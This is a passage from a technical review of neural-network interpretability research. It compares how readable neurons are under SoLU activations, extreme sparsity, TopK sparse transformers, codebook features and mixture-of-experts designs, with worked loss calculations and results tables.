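Explanations of neurons can be checked unusually well in the one-layer model because, leaving aside complications from LayerNorm, its neurons affect the output only by directly raising or lowering the scores of possible next tokens. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores shows which tokens the neuron promotes. One neuron appeared to fire on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed-case letters and digits. Its output weights supported this explanation by raising the scores of random-looking mixed-case fragments and lowering those of common English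 words.

In larger models, neurons near the input often responded to words that the tokenizer had split into pieces, or to a token in a particular language. Three separate neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, but not in English. Neurons near the output often turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers". Neurons in the middle layers were more abstract. For example, one fired on numbers only when they were counts of people.

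Some neurons also seemed to split as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular characters in that text, such as "3".

The gain was especially noticeable in the first MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress there with ordinary models despite considerable effort, but they could easily understand many of that layer's neurons in SoLU models. They were not highly confident in most of their individual explanations because they examined each neuron only briefly. But their explanation of the base64 neuron, at least, is based on more than the neuron's strongest activations.

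### How LayerNorm can bring suppressed features back

SoLU was meant to discourage superposition, but it reduced model performance. Adding LayerNorm restored the performance, and Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that it did so partly by letting superposition back in.

If the network spreads a feature over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1), the exponentials of 1 and −1 are 2.72 and 0.37, and the four exponentials add up to 6.17. The softmax share is 0.44 for each positive input and 0.06 for each negative one. SoLU multiplies each input by its share and outputs (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which is less than a third as long as the original vector.

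The LayerNorm then subtracts the mean of these numbers, 0.19, which leaves (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25). It divides the result by its standard deviation, 0.25, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1). This completely undoes what SoLU did to the feature, before any learned scale or constant is applied.

It would have done the same for a much weaker feature. If the inputs were (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), SoLU would output values no larger than 0.03, which are easy to dismiss as noise. The LayerNorm would still turn them into (1, −1, 1, −1), because dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in overall size.

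But suppressed features do not always come back. Suppose the first neuron also has its own feature, which sets the neuron's input to 4.

| Features present | Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread feature only | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Single-neuron feature only | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Both | (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, −0.002, 0.02, −0.002) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

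When both features are present, the result is almost the same as for the single-neuron feature alone, so the spread feature has practically vanished. When the spread feature is alone, it reaches W₂ at full strength. This matches the proposal by Elhage and colleagues that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever any is present, while features that stay spread across neurons have a large effect only when none of the first kind is active.

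The LayerNorm also cancels part of SoLU itself. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and LayerNorm ignores any factor that all the values share. Therefore

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A model that used x · exp(x) as its activation function, followed by LayerNorm, would make exactly the same predictions as one that used SoLU followed by LayerNorm. The softmax's division by the total changes only the numbers that a researcher sees before the LayerNorm. SoLU still makes strong neurons dominate weak ones, because the exponential widens the gaps between them. Inputs of 4 and 1 differ by a factor of 4, but their outputs differ by a factor of about 80. The LayerNorm does remove the penalty for a layer in which every neuron is weak.

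### Looking for the hidden features

If the LayerNorm restores spread features, it should make a neuron's unrelated uses more visible, so weak activations should look less coherent after it than before it. In the table, the first neuron's output is almost nine times as large for the single-neuron feature as for the spread feature before the LayerNorm, but less than twice as large after it.

Elhage and colleagues compared text that activated neurons at different strengths, before and after the LayerNorm. They had the strong impression that neurons which seemed interpretable had many more unrelated activations after it, especially weak ones. To test this a little more objectively, one of them chose a neuron that appeared to respond to "left" and "right", mostly where the words described parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak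 activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm.

The smuggling hypothesis predicts this result, but the check covered only one neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew which ones came from after the LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the check was informal and not blinded, but they found the effect striking enough to believe. The check also does not show that the unrelated activations improve the model's predictions, which they would have to do to explain the recovered performance.

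Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, looked for such an effect in a one-layer SoLU model. They took the weakest 10 per cent of activations at each token, set the corresponding values after the LayerNorm to zero, and measured how much the loss changed. They found no distinct group of weak but important activations. They also examined tokens where the MLP layer mattered to the prediction but no single neuron stood out, and found that the LayerNorm did not enlarge activations at those tokens more than at others.

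These results weaken the hypothesis only slightly. If a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, removing one neuron should change very little, so the first test could miss the feature. The second test suited the question better, but Bagiński and colleagues did all of this work in a hackathon with a limited set of prompts. They warn that they did not check their results carefully, and they consider the question unresolved.

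A different experiment suggests that SoLU may also change what the model stores in the residual stream. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, a technique called stitching. They trained only a linear map between the two halves. If the early layers provide the information the later layers use, the combined model should still predict text well.

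Brown and colleagues used small SoLU and GELU models with three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, feeding SoLU representations into a GELU model raised the loss more than feeding GELU representations into a SoLU model. They suggest that GELU models may represent strictly more information useful for predicting text, and conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. Ordinary performance tests would not reveal such a difference, because they always use a model's early layers with the later layers that trained alongside them.

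But part of the asymmetry could come from the later layers. When Brown and colleagues stitched each model to itself, the SoLU models had a smaller penalty than the GELU models. SoLU models therefore seem easier to stitch in general, perhaps because their later layers are less affected by an imperfect connection. The result is at best suggestive evidence of lost information, and Brown and colleagues do not know whether it would hold in much larger models.

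### How the researchers judged SoLU, then and later

Elhage and colleagues called SoLU a "double-edged sword". They could understand many more features than before, but suspected that many others were essential to the model's performance and harder to study than in an ordinary model. They worried most that someone who looked only at SoLU activations could miss these features and believe they understood everything. On balance, they still considered SoLU an improvement because it gave them access to layers they had been unable to interpret.

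Elhage and colleagues also took the results as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU discouraged it and recovered when the LayerNorm made it possible again. But their original reason for adding the LayerNorm suggests another explanation. If SoLU outputs were badly scaled and made training difficult, normalising them would restore performance even without hidden features. The researchers claim only that smuggling accounts for at least part of the recovery, and their experiments do not separate the two effects.

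Later researchers have treated the smuggling more as a fact. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it as SoLU's main limitation. They infer that restricting one part of a network may not remove the pressure to compress features, and see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making most of its weights zero. The inference is reasonable, but the direct evidence they cite for the smuggling is still the original paper. Korznikov and colleagues conclude instead that soft sparsity guarantees nothing about a neuron's meaning, which is one reason their own model sets all but a fixed number of activations to exactly zero.

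SoLU did not become a standard component of language models, and researchers have mostly used it in small models built for interpretability research. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), for instance, tests a tool for describing neurons on a six-layer SoLU model, chosen because its neurons are supposed to be easier to interpret. A later review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), calls SoLU transformers uncommon and lists the tool's dependence on them as a limitation.

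The most serious doubt about the headline result comes from a note that Elhage and colleagues added after publication. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning among its strongest activations would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them less optimistic, at least when researchers design a model so that its strong activations have a single meaning. SoLU comes close to this because it amplifies strong activations and shrinks the weak ones, where other meanings might remain. They concluded that the measure is probably a poor guide for choosing between architectures, which is what they had used it for.

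The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore good evidence that SoLU gave more neurons a recognisable main meaning, but weak evidence that it gave them only one meaning. Bricken and colleagues examined activations of every strength, not only the strongest, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which the note recommends as a more principled approach.

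## Can a neuron have several meanings when only one neuron fires?

SoLU made most activations small but not zero, so a neuron's weak activations could still carry other meanings. Anthropic's researchers also tried much stricter sparsity, including training language models in which only one neuron was active at a time. Bricken and colleagues had expected sparse training to produce readable neurons but much worse predictions, and thought such models would be very useful for research even if they were too weak for practical use. But even with only one neuron active at a time, neurons could still be polysemantic, and the researchers concluded that the approach is "fundamentally non-viable".

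Bricken and colleagues attribute this result to the training objective. They argue that a language model often predicts text better when a neuron represents several features ambiguously than when it represents one feature clearly and the model ignores the rest. Superposition can't explain the result, because it stores features as combinations of at least two active neurons.

### What Anthropic published about the experiments

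*Towards Monosemanticity* covers these models in a few sentences. According to its list of author contributions, Brian Chen ran the experiments and produced models whose neurons "typically activated in isolation". Bricken and colleagues don't report the models' sizes, losses or neuron counts. They also don't report what share of the neurons was polysemantic, or how that compares with an ordinary model. So the experiments are evidence that polysemantic neurons can survive extreme sparsity, but they don't show whether such neurons became rarer. Much of the case therefore rests on a small worked example, which Chen also devised.

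### Four features and one neuron

The example has four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, each a quarter of the time, and each is followed by a different next token. The model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't.

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model has narrowed the next token down to n equally likely options, it does best by giving each a probability of 1/n, for a loss of ln n. With no neuron, the loss here would be ln 4, or about 1.39.

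If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and has three options left otherwise:

loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two options left:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss. Bricken and colleagues think the same thing happens in larger networks with extreme sparsity, because one can consider each neuron separately, with the inputs that make it fire.

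### When there are enough neurons

The paper works through only the one-neuron case, but the calculation extends easily to larger layers, and the result then depends on how many neurons there are. Suppose there are eight equally likely features and two neurons, of which at most one can fire. The layer can send three signals: the first neuron fires, the second fires, or neither does. If each neuron takes one feature, six features are left to share the silent signal, and the loss is (6/8) ln 6, or about 1.34. Dividing the features into groups of three, three and two gives

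(3/8) ln 3 + (3/8) ln 3 + (2/8) ln 2 ≈ 1.00

The same arithmetic for other layer sizes gives:

| Neurons, at most one active | Loss with one feature per neuron | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

With seven neurons, the layer can distinguish all eight features, because it can represent the eighth by having no neuron fire. Even with six neurons, having features share a neuron no longer helps. The example therefore gives a reason for polysemantic neurons only when there are clearly more features than neurons.

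Letting more neurons fire at once also removes the ambiguity. If up to two of four neurons can fire, there are 11 possible patterns, more than enough for eight features. But only five of those patterns use fewer than two neurons, so at least three features would each need a pair of neurons, which is superposition again.

### How well the example fits real text

Features of text probably outnumber neurons by a wide margin. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and larger autoencoders continued to yield new and rarer features. But many of the new features were finer versions of old ones. The autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64 text, while the autoencoder with 4,096 had three, including one that responded more to letters and one that responded more to digits. Most people would still say that a neuron covering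 all three had a single, broad meaning.

The loss also affects which features share a neuron. In the four-feature example, every feature predicts a different token, so the loss is the same whether A shares a neuron with B or with C. If A and B are instead followed by the same token, a neuron that fires on A and B gives a loss of about 0.35, while one that fires on A and C gives 0.69. Combining features therefore raises the loss least when they have similar effects on the next token. Such features sometimes also look similar to a human reader, as the kinds of base64 do, but not always.

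Unequal feature frequencies can favour neurons with a single meaning. If A is present half the time and the other three features a sixth of the time each, firing on A alone gives a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for firing on A and B. Under the example's assumptions, an on/off neuron lowers the loss most when it fires about half the time, but few features of text are that common. A neuron that fires on a single feature present 1 per cent of the time lowers the loss by about 0.056. Adding a second feature of the same frequency gives a reduction of 0.098 in total, so there is strong pressure for rare features to share a neuron.

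Real features also overlap, unlike those in the example. A text can be both German and legal, but if only one neuron may fire, separate neurons for "German" and "legal" cannot both fire. The layer could instead have one neuron for German legal text, another for other German text and a third for other legal text. Each would be interpretable, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features, which makes the shortage of neurons worse.

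Bricken and colleagues found combinations of this kind even in sparse autoencoders, where many features can be active together. They found hundreds of features for the word "the", such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics, and suspect that this partly reflects the language model itself. Adding a general prediction for what follows "the" to a general prediction for physics text gives a vaguer prediction than a dedicated feature for "the" in physics.

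### Why squared error gives a different answer

Jermyn and colleagues used squared error to train their toy networks, in which many neurons had exactly one meaning. Applying squared error to the four-feature example shows why the choice of loss matters. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each token and that token's target, which is 1 if the token comes next and 0 if it doesn't.

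| Frequency of A (the rest split equally) | Objective | Loss if the neuron fires on A | Loss if it fires on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 25% | squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 34% | cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 34% | squared error | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 50% | cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 50% | squared error | 0.33 | 0.42 |

If features are equally frequent, the squared errors of g features that share a signal add up to g − 1. Moving a feature from one group to another therefore leaves the total squared error unchanged, as long as neither group is empty. The group's cross-entropy adds up to g ln g, which grows faster as the group gets larger. Total cross-entropy is therefore lowest when groups are similar in size, and higher when the leftover features all share one large group.

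Once A is even slightly more common than the other features, squared error favours giving it the neuron to itself, while cross-entropy does so only when A is present more than 40 per cent of the time. This fits the more general analysis in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), in which a network divides limited capacity among features. In this analysis, features share neurons only when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them. If one feature would benefit more than the others, it gets more capacity until the benefits are equal or it has a full share.

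Bricken and colleagues make the same distinction between the two objectives. They add that later work on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses Jermyn and colleagues found were specific to their task. Sparse autoencoders also train on squared error, which is one reason the Anthropic team expected them to avoid the problem.

### Two neurons from the sparse models

A few months later, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Brian Chen and Chris Olah described two neurons from one-block language models they had trained to have sparse activations. Anthropic asked readers to treat these notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Still, the two neurons suggest that a neuron in a real model can have several meanings in ways the on/off example leaves out.

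One neuron fired very rarely, and mainly on three kinds of text: "it's", "and/", and phrases such as "many of" or "some of". No other neuron fired to distinguish them, but the model still made sensible predictions for each, because the residual stream already carries information about the current word. Suppose the neuron adds 4 to the score of each of three tokens, one suited to each kind of text, and the residual stream adds another 4 to the right one. The neuron raises all three above the rest of the vocabulary, and the residual stream makes the right one about 55 times as likely as either of the others.

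Chen and Olah call this superposition between the neuron and the residual stream. They consider it worse than superposition inside the MLP layer because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Unrelated features can share a neuron with little harm to the model's performance if information in the residual stream distinguishes them. Sharing did more harm in the four-feature example, where the neuron was the model's only source of information.

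To rule this out, the researchers trained another model in which the output of the MLP layer replaced the residual stream instead of being added to it. This model predicted text much worse. Even on inputs where only one neuron fired, they found a neuron with two unrelated meanings. It fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy". The model predicted words such as "was" and "said" when the neuron fired weakly, and "acy" when it fired strongly.

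A single neuron's activation can have several meanings because the model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax. In Anthropic's illustration, the activation x is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the scores of the matching tokens are x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8.

| Feature present | Activation | Scores for tokens A, B, C | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 0, −3 | 0.72 |
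| B | 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 0.58 |
| C | 3 | 3, 6, 7 | 0.72 |

The right token always has the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the model almost certain of it. A fourth score of 7x − 15 would let the neuron represent D with an activation of 4. One neuron could then bring the loss in the original example close to zero, while an on/off neuron can't get it below 0.69. All these activations are positive, so requiring activations to be non-negative would not prevent a neuron from having several meanings.

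Extra neurons do not guarantee that each neuron will have a single meaning. Seven on/off neurons can distinguish eight features perfectly, but so can fewer neurons that fire at different strengths, and the loss alone does little to favor either solution. In a preliminary report, Victor Lecomte proposed that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally during training, even when there is no shortage of neurons.

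### Fully monosemantic or only more readable

Bricken and colleagues claim that changing a model's architecture cannot produce a fully monosemantic language model. The four-feature example supports this for layers with too few neurons, and the neuron that fired at two strengths suggests that the problem could persist in wider layers. Neither proves that every sparse language model must have polysemantic neurons. The four-feature example compares possible solutions by their loss, but the solution that training finds also depends on the layer's width, how many neurons can fire and the starting point.

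The published results don't show that sparsity fails to make neurons any more readable, because they include no comparison with ordinary neurons. The researchers' criticisms of the approach also vary in strength. *Towards Monosemanticity* calls it "fundamentally non-viable", "insufficient to prevent polysemanticity" and "less promising", while in the later note, Anthropic says only that the counterexample led the team to "deprioritize" it. By then, the team's main worry was that sparsity might replace superposition within a layer with something even harder to study.

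Sparse models can have much more readable neurons on average while some neurons keep several meanings. The Sparse Transformer, a language model by Korznikov and colleagues, reached an AutoInterp score of 0.866. They discuss earlier sparse architectures but do not mention Anthropic's one-active-neuron models. Two differences from those models matter to the argument. Their model has eight active neurons per layer, which can convey far more combinations than one, and it trained on simple children's stories, which probably contain fewer features than the varied text most language models train on.

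## How readable are language models trained with only a few active neurons?

Unlike Anthropic, Korznikov and colleagues published a comparison of their sparse model, the Sparse Transformer, with ordinary models. They trained 35 small language models, each with five layers and eight attention heads per layer, on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Every model started from the same random seed and trained on about 4.9 billion tokens in the same order.

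The models differ in how many neurons each MLP layer has and how many of them can fire at each token. In the main model, TopK lets only about one neuron in a thousand fire. The dense models have no TopK step, so any number of their neurons can fire.

### Separating sparsity from width

On the AutoInterp score, where guessing gives 0.5, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
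|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dense model | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192, of which 8 fire | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The dense model with 1,024 neurons predicts text about as well as the sparse one, so a difference in predictive ability does not explain the gap between 0.605 and 0.866. But the sparse model has eight times as many neurons, and Jermyn and colleagues' results on toy networks suggest that extra neurons alone can make each neuron more readable.

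The dense model with 8,192 neurons tests this, because it has the same number of parameters and training data as the sparse model and differs only in lacking the TopK step. Making the dense layer eight times wider raised the score by 0.06, which could be chance because the intervals overlap. Adding TopK at the same width raised it by another 0.20.

The comparison at equal width also has a weakness. The wide dense model predicts text better than the sparse one, because the loss in these models falls as either the width or the number of active neurons rises. The dense model's neurons might therefore represent finer distinctions that a short description misses. The comparison at equal loss avoids this problem, and both comparisons favour the sparse model by a wide margin, so sparsity is the most likely cause of the difference in readability. Non-negativity can't be the cause, because all four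 models use ReLUs.

### Twenty neurons up close

Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons, four from each layer, and found a specific concept for each. They looked at text that activated each neuron at its peak strength, at about half its peak and at about a tenth of its peak. This makes it possible to check the weak activations, where SoLU neurons might have kept their other meanings.

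One neuron in the middle layer fires most strongly on "lesson" in phrases like "learned a hard lesson", often at the end of a story. At half strength it still fires on "lesson", and at a tenth it fires on "lesson" or on "that" in "learned that". It seems to have the same meaning at every strength.

Another neuron, in the fourth layer, is less consistent. It fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a surprising object, such as a lit firework that a girl sees in a garden. At a tenth of that strength, it also fires where no surprising object follows, such as on "that" when a princess hears that her brother is tired, and on "It" when a character regrets throwing away a telephone. The researchers knew they were looking at the sparse model, and they don't provide a matching set of neurons from a dense model.

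A neuron's weights provide another check on its meaning. For example, a neuron in the last layer fires on "sure" in "made sure", and its value vector is much closer to the output vector for "to", which usually comes next, than to that of any other token. Its key is harder to interpret, since the closest input tokens include "uninterrupted", "Bomber" and "Scalia". A neuron in the last layer gets its input from the residual stream after earlier layers have changed it, so its key need not resemble any input word. Keys in the first layer can be clearer. The key of a neuron there that fires on "good" and "great" is close to "Good", "Thank" and "exceptionally".

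### Small circuits, with and without backups

The 11-neuron circuit for "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" shows how such neurons work together. Some neurons in the first layer fire on "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent a named character and a state related to hunger. Neurons in the last three layers carry forward the prediction that a verb comes next and raise the probability of "eat". The prompt has about ten tokens and at most 40 neurons can fire at each, so the circuit contains 11 of at most about 400 active neurons.

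To test the hunger neuron, Korznikov and colleagues forced its activation to −5 times its usual size. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative in normal operation, so this test puts the model in a state it could not otherwise reach. The result is better evidence about what the neuron's value vector does than about what the model would predict if Jack were not hungry.

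The researchers then searched for circuits on 15 more prompts, each with a next token to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.8. For 14 of them, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer reached a faithfulness of 0.95. Including the one for Jack's prompt, the successful circuits had a median size of 12 neurons. The table shows some of the variation.

| Prompt | Next token | Neurons needed | Completeness at that size (lower is better) |
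|---|---|---|---|
| She drank the hot soup and felt much | better | 10 | 0.04 |
| The cat saw a mouse and started to | chase | 13 | 0.47 |
| She brushed her hair and looked in the | mirror | 3 | 0.91 |
| She put on her shoes and ran out the | door | 49 | 0.02 |
| He wrapped the gift in colorful shiny | paper | more than 50 | – |

Nine of the 15 successful circuits had a completeness of 0.2 or lower, and the other six ranged from 0.33 to 0.91. The three neurons in the circuit for "mirror" are nearly enough to produce the word, but without them the model still gives it about 90 per cent of its usual probability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways that support the same token. Someone who read only those three neurons would miss other pathways that work almost as well.

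The paper reports no circuits for the dense models. The Sparse Transformer's circuits have a median of 12 neurons, far fewer than the roughly 100 that Arora and colleagues needed in an ordinary language model, but they studied a different task in a different model. The circuits show that the Sparse Transformer can be read at this level, but not how much of that is due to sparsity.

### What the design leaves open

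Korznikov and colleagues trained each model only once, so the intervals around their scores can't include differences between training runs. *Training for Interpretability*, a self-published essay, provides a partial check. It describes a six-layer model, trained on TinyStories, in which only 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer could fire. It measures polysemanticity by the entropy of a neuron's activity across categories of context, which is high when the neuron fires in many kinds of context. This entropy fell by about 30 per cent, while perplexity on held-out stories rose from 19.8 to 20.5.

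The author also inspected 20 neurons from each model and rated 9 from the sparse model monosemantic, compared with 5 from the ordinary one. This difference could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction as the earlier result. The sparse model keeps the activations with the largest magnitude, so some may be negative.

The essay also reports that a penalty on correlations between neurons reduced those correlations by about 40 per cent but increased polysemanticity by about 15 per cent. Two neurons can be uncorrelated even if each responds to a mixture of unrelated things.

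Both experiments used children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their neurons specialise in surface syntax, characters' states and simple narrative conventions, and that a model this small cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

The Sparse Transformer also restricts only its MLP layers, leaving its attention heads and residual stream unrestricted. A neuron could therefore still share its meanings with the residual stream, as Chen and Olah found in one of Anthropic's sparse models. The circuits likewise include only MLP neurons and leave attention running as usual.

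### Units that are either on or off

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, made attention sparse instead, and removed differences in activation strength. They gave each attention head a codebook, a long list of learned vectors called codes. At every token, the model compares the head's output with each code, picks the k codes closest to it in direction and replaces the output with their sum.

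Each code is either on or off, so it can't be negative. It also can't mean one thing when it fires weakly and another when it fires strongly, as Anthropic's neuron for pronouns and "diplomacy" did. One reason Tamkin and colleagues mention for preferring codes is the worry that weak activations carry information that a person reading them would miss.

They added codebooks to trained models and continued training. Their language models have eight active codes per attention head. In a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, the loss was 1.66 with codebooks and 1.57 without. In a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, adding codebooks raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74, about that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

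To compare codes with neurons, Tamkin and colleagues picked codes that seemed to have simple meanings, such as one that fires on years beginning with 2. They wrote a text-matching rule for each code and measured its precision, the share of its activations that fit the rule. Then they searched the network for the neuron with the highest precision on the same rule while catching as many of the true cases as the code did. On average, the codes' precision was more than 30 per cent higher. This test favours codes, because the researchers started from codes that already looked readable and did not also start from readable neurons and search for matching codes.

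They also ran a test where they knew the features in advance. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a random process with 100 states, each written as two digits. With codebooks in both the attention heads and the MLP layers, and one active code per codebook, the codes for states had an average precision of 97 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the best neurons. However, this model scored only 64 per cent for generating valid moves between states, compared with 97 per cent for the original model.

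Switching codes on gives better evidence that they have the meanings people give them. When the researchers replaced all the active codes in certain heads of the Wikipedia model with codes for football, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5 to 95 per cent. Even so, a code may not fire where a reader would expect. One code for fighting can fire on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it.

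### Experts as readable units

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. It is equivalent to one very wide MLP layer in which the neurons of unselected experts are all zero. Large models use this design to save computation, but some researchers have adapted it to make models easier to read.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing so many separately would take too much memory, so one version of Monet stores 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves, and forms an expert from any pair. Leaving out constants, the expert made of lower half i and upper half j computes

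Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx)

The router scores each half, and the product of the two scores is the expert's routing score. The scores come from a softmax, so they are never negative, whatever happens inside the expert. Park and colleagues treat these routing scores as the experts' activations.

Their largest models have 4.1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of varied text. The better of the two versions averaged 0.511 on eight standard tests, compared with 0.520 for a dense model of similar size, so the design seems to reduce performance only slightly.

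The evidence for readability is less systematic. Park and colleagues show experts for chemical compounds and US states, and two separate experts that respond to "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". But the "Bay Area" label leaves out most of what activates that expert. Of the ten strong activations they list for it, seven are on the word "Water" in the names of water agencies, such as the Portland Water Bureau.

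They also removed groups of experts. In a model trained on code, removing the experts that specialised in Python lowered the success rate on Python problems by 30.6 percentage points, but on other languages by only 1.1 points on average. In a similar test on academic subjects, about 2.2 per cent of experts specialised in each subject, or nearly 6,000 per layer. A group that large can be specialised even if many of its experts have several meanings.

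### A comparison on chess

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, compared several model designs on chess, where researchers can check exactly what is on the board. They trained eight-layer models to predict the next character in game records. For each property of the board, such as a knight on a particular square, they found the neuron that detected it best. Coverage is the average F1 score of these neurons, which penalises both false alarms and misses. Reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered from neurons that reliably detect its properties.

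| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, the version described above | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, a standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X is the design that Yang and colleagues propose. It has eight experts with 2,048 ReLU neurons each, two of which are active at each token, and its router favours experts in which few neurons would fire. Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number. It treats an expert's input weights as draws from normal distributions, which means each neuron's input is also normally distributed, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s that depend on the token. The expected number of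 active neurons is then

2,048 × Φ(μ/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. If μ/s is −1 for one expert and −2 for another, the router expects about 325 active neurons in one and 47 in the other, and gives the second a higher score. MoE-X is non-negative as well as sparse, because it multiplies ReLU activations by positive routing weights.

MoE-X did best on both measures, but the comparison gives it an advantage over the dense models. Yang and colleagues matched the number of parameters active at each token, so the dense models have 4,096 neurons per layer while Switch and MoE-X have 16,384. Coverage uses the best neuron for each property, and a larger layer has more chances to contain a good one.

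The results give little evidence that non-negativity alone makes a model more interpretable. The dense ReLU model scored below the dense GELU model on both measures. Replacing GELUs with ReLUs in the Switch model's experts raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 but barely changed coverage, which went from 0.424 to 0.418. That change also reduced the average number of non-zero neurons from about 4,091 to 166, so any benefit may come from sparsity. In preliminary experiments, sparser activations usually improved coverage, but the sparsest setting was not always best.

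SoLU and Monet also scored below the plain GELU model, and Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support. They suspect Monet's experts are too dependent on each other. If the router selects lower halves 1 and 2 and upper halves 5 and 6, all four combinations become active, so it can't select only experts (1, 5) and (2, 6). But Yang and colleagues scored the neurons inside Monet's experts, whereas Park and colleagues interpreted whole experts. The low score doesn't directly contradict Park and colleagues' claims, but it suggests that Monet's neurons are no easier to read than ordinary ones.

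Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text. They had a language model describe 1,000 of MoE-X's neurons and predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. They drew equal numbers of activating texts from each tenth of a neuron's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. This test is stricter than the Sparse Transformer's, which mostly sampled strong activations. Neurons in a small MoE-X model did about as well as features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from GPT-2, and those in a medium-sized model did better.

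### Larger models that nobody designed to be readable

Many of the largest language models are now mixtures of experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee studied whether these models' neurons are already easier to read, using models that include the open OLMo family. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a concept from only k neurons. If a concept is spread over many neurons, a probe with one neuron should do much worse than a probe with several.

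Single neurons in experts often detected a concept almost perfectly, while probes on dense models did poorly with one neuron and improved with more. The gap grew as routing became sparser. A good score shows that a neuron separates a concept from the other texts in the test, but the neuron might still respond to something the test did not include. Models in such a comparison can differ in size and training data as well as in routing.

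Herbst and colleagues suggest that sparsity pushes whole experts towards a single meaning too. Park and colleagues found no sign of this in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters. None of its experts was at least twice as likely to be selected for one academic subject as for any other, which was their standard for specialisation. Academic subjects may be the wrong categories for describing what an expert does. The evidence for individual neurons is stronger, and it does not depend on non-negativity, because OLMo models use SwiGLU, which lets activations take either sign.

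## What has the Dragon Hatchling model shown about sparse and positive activations?

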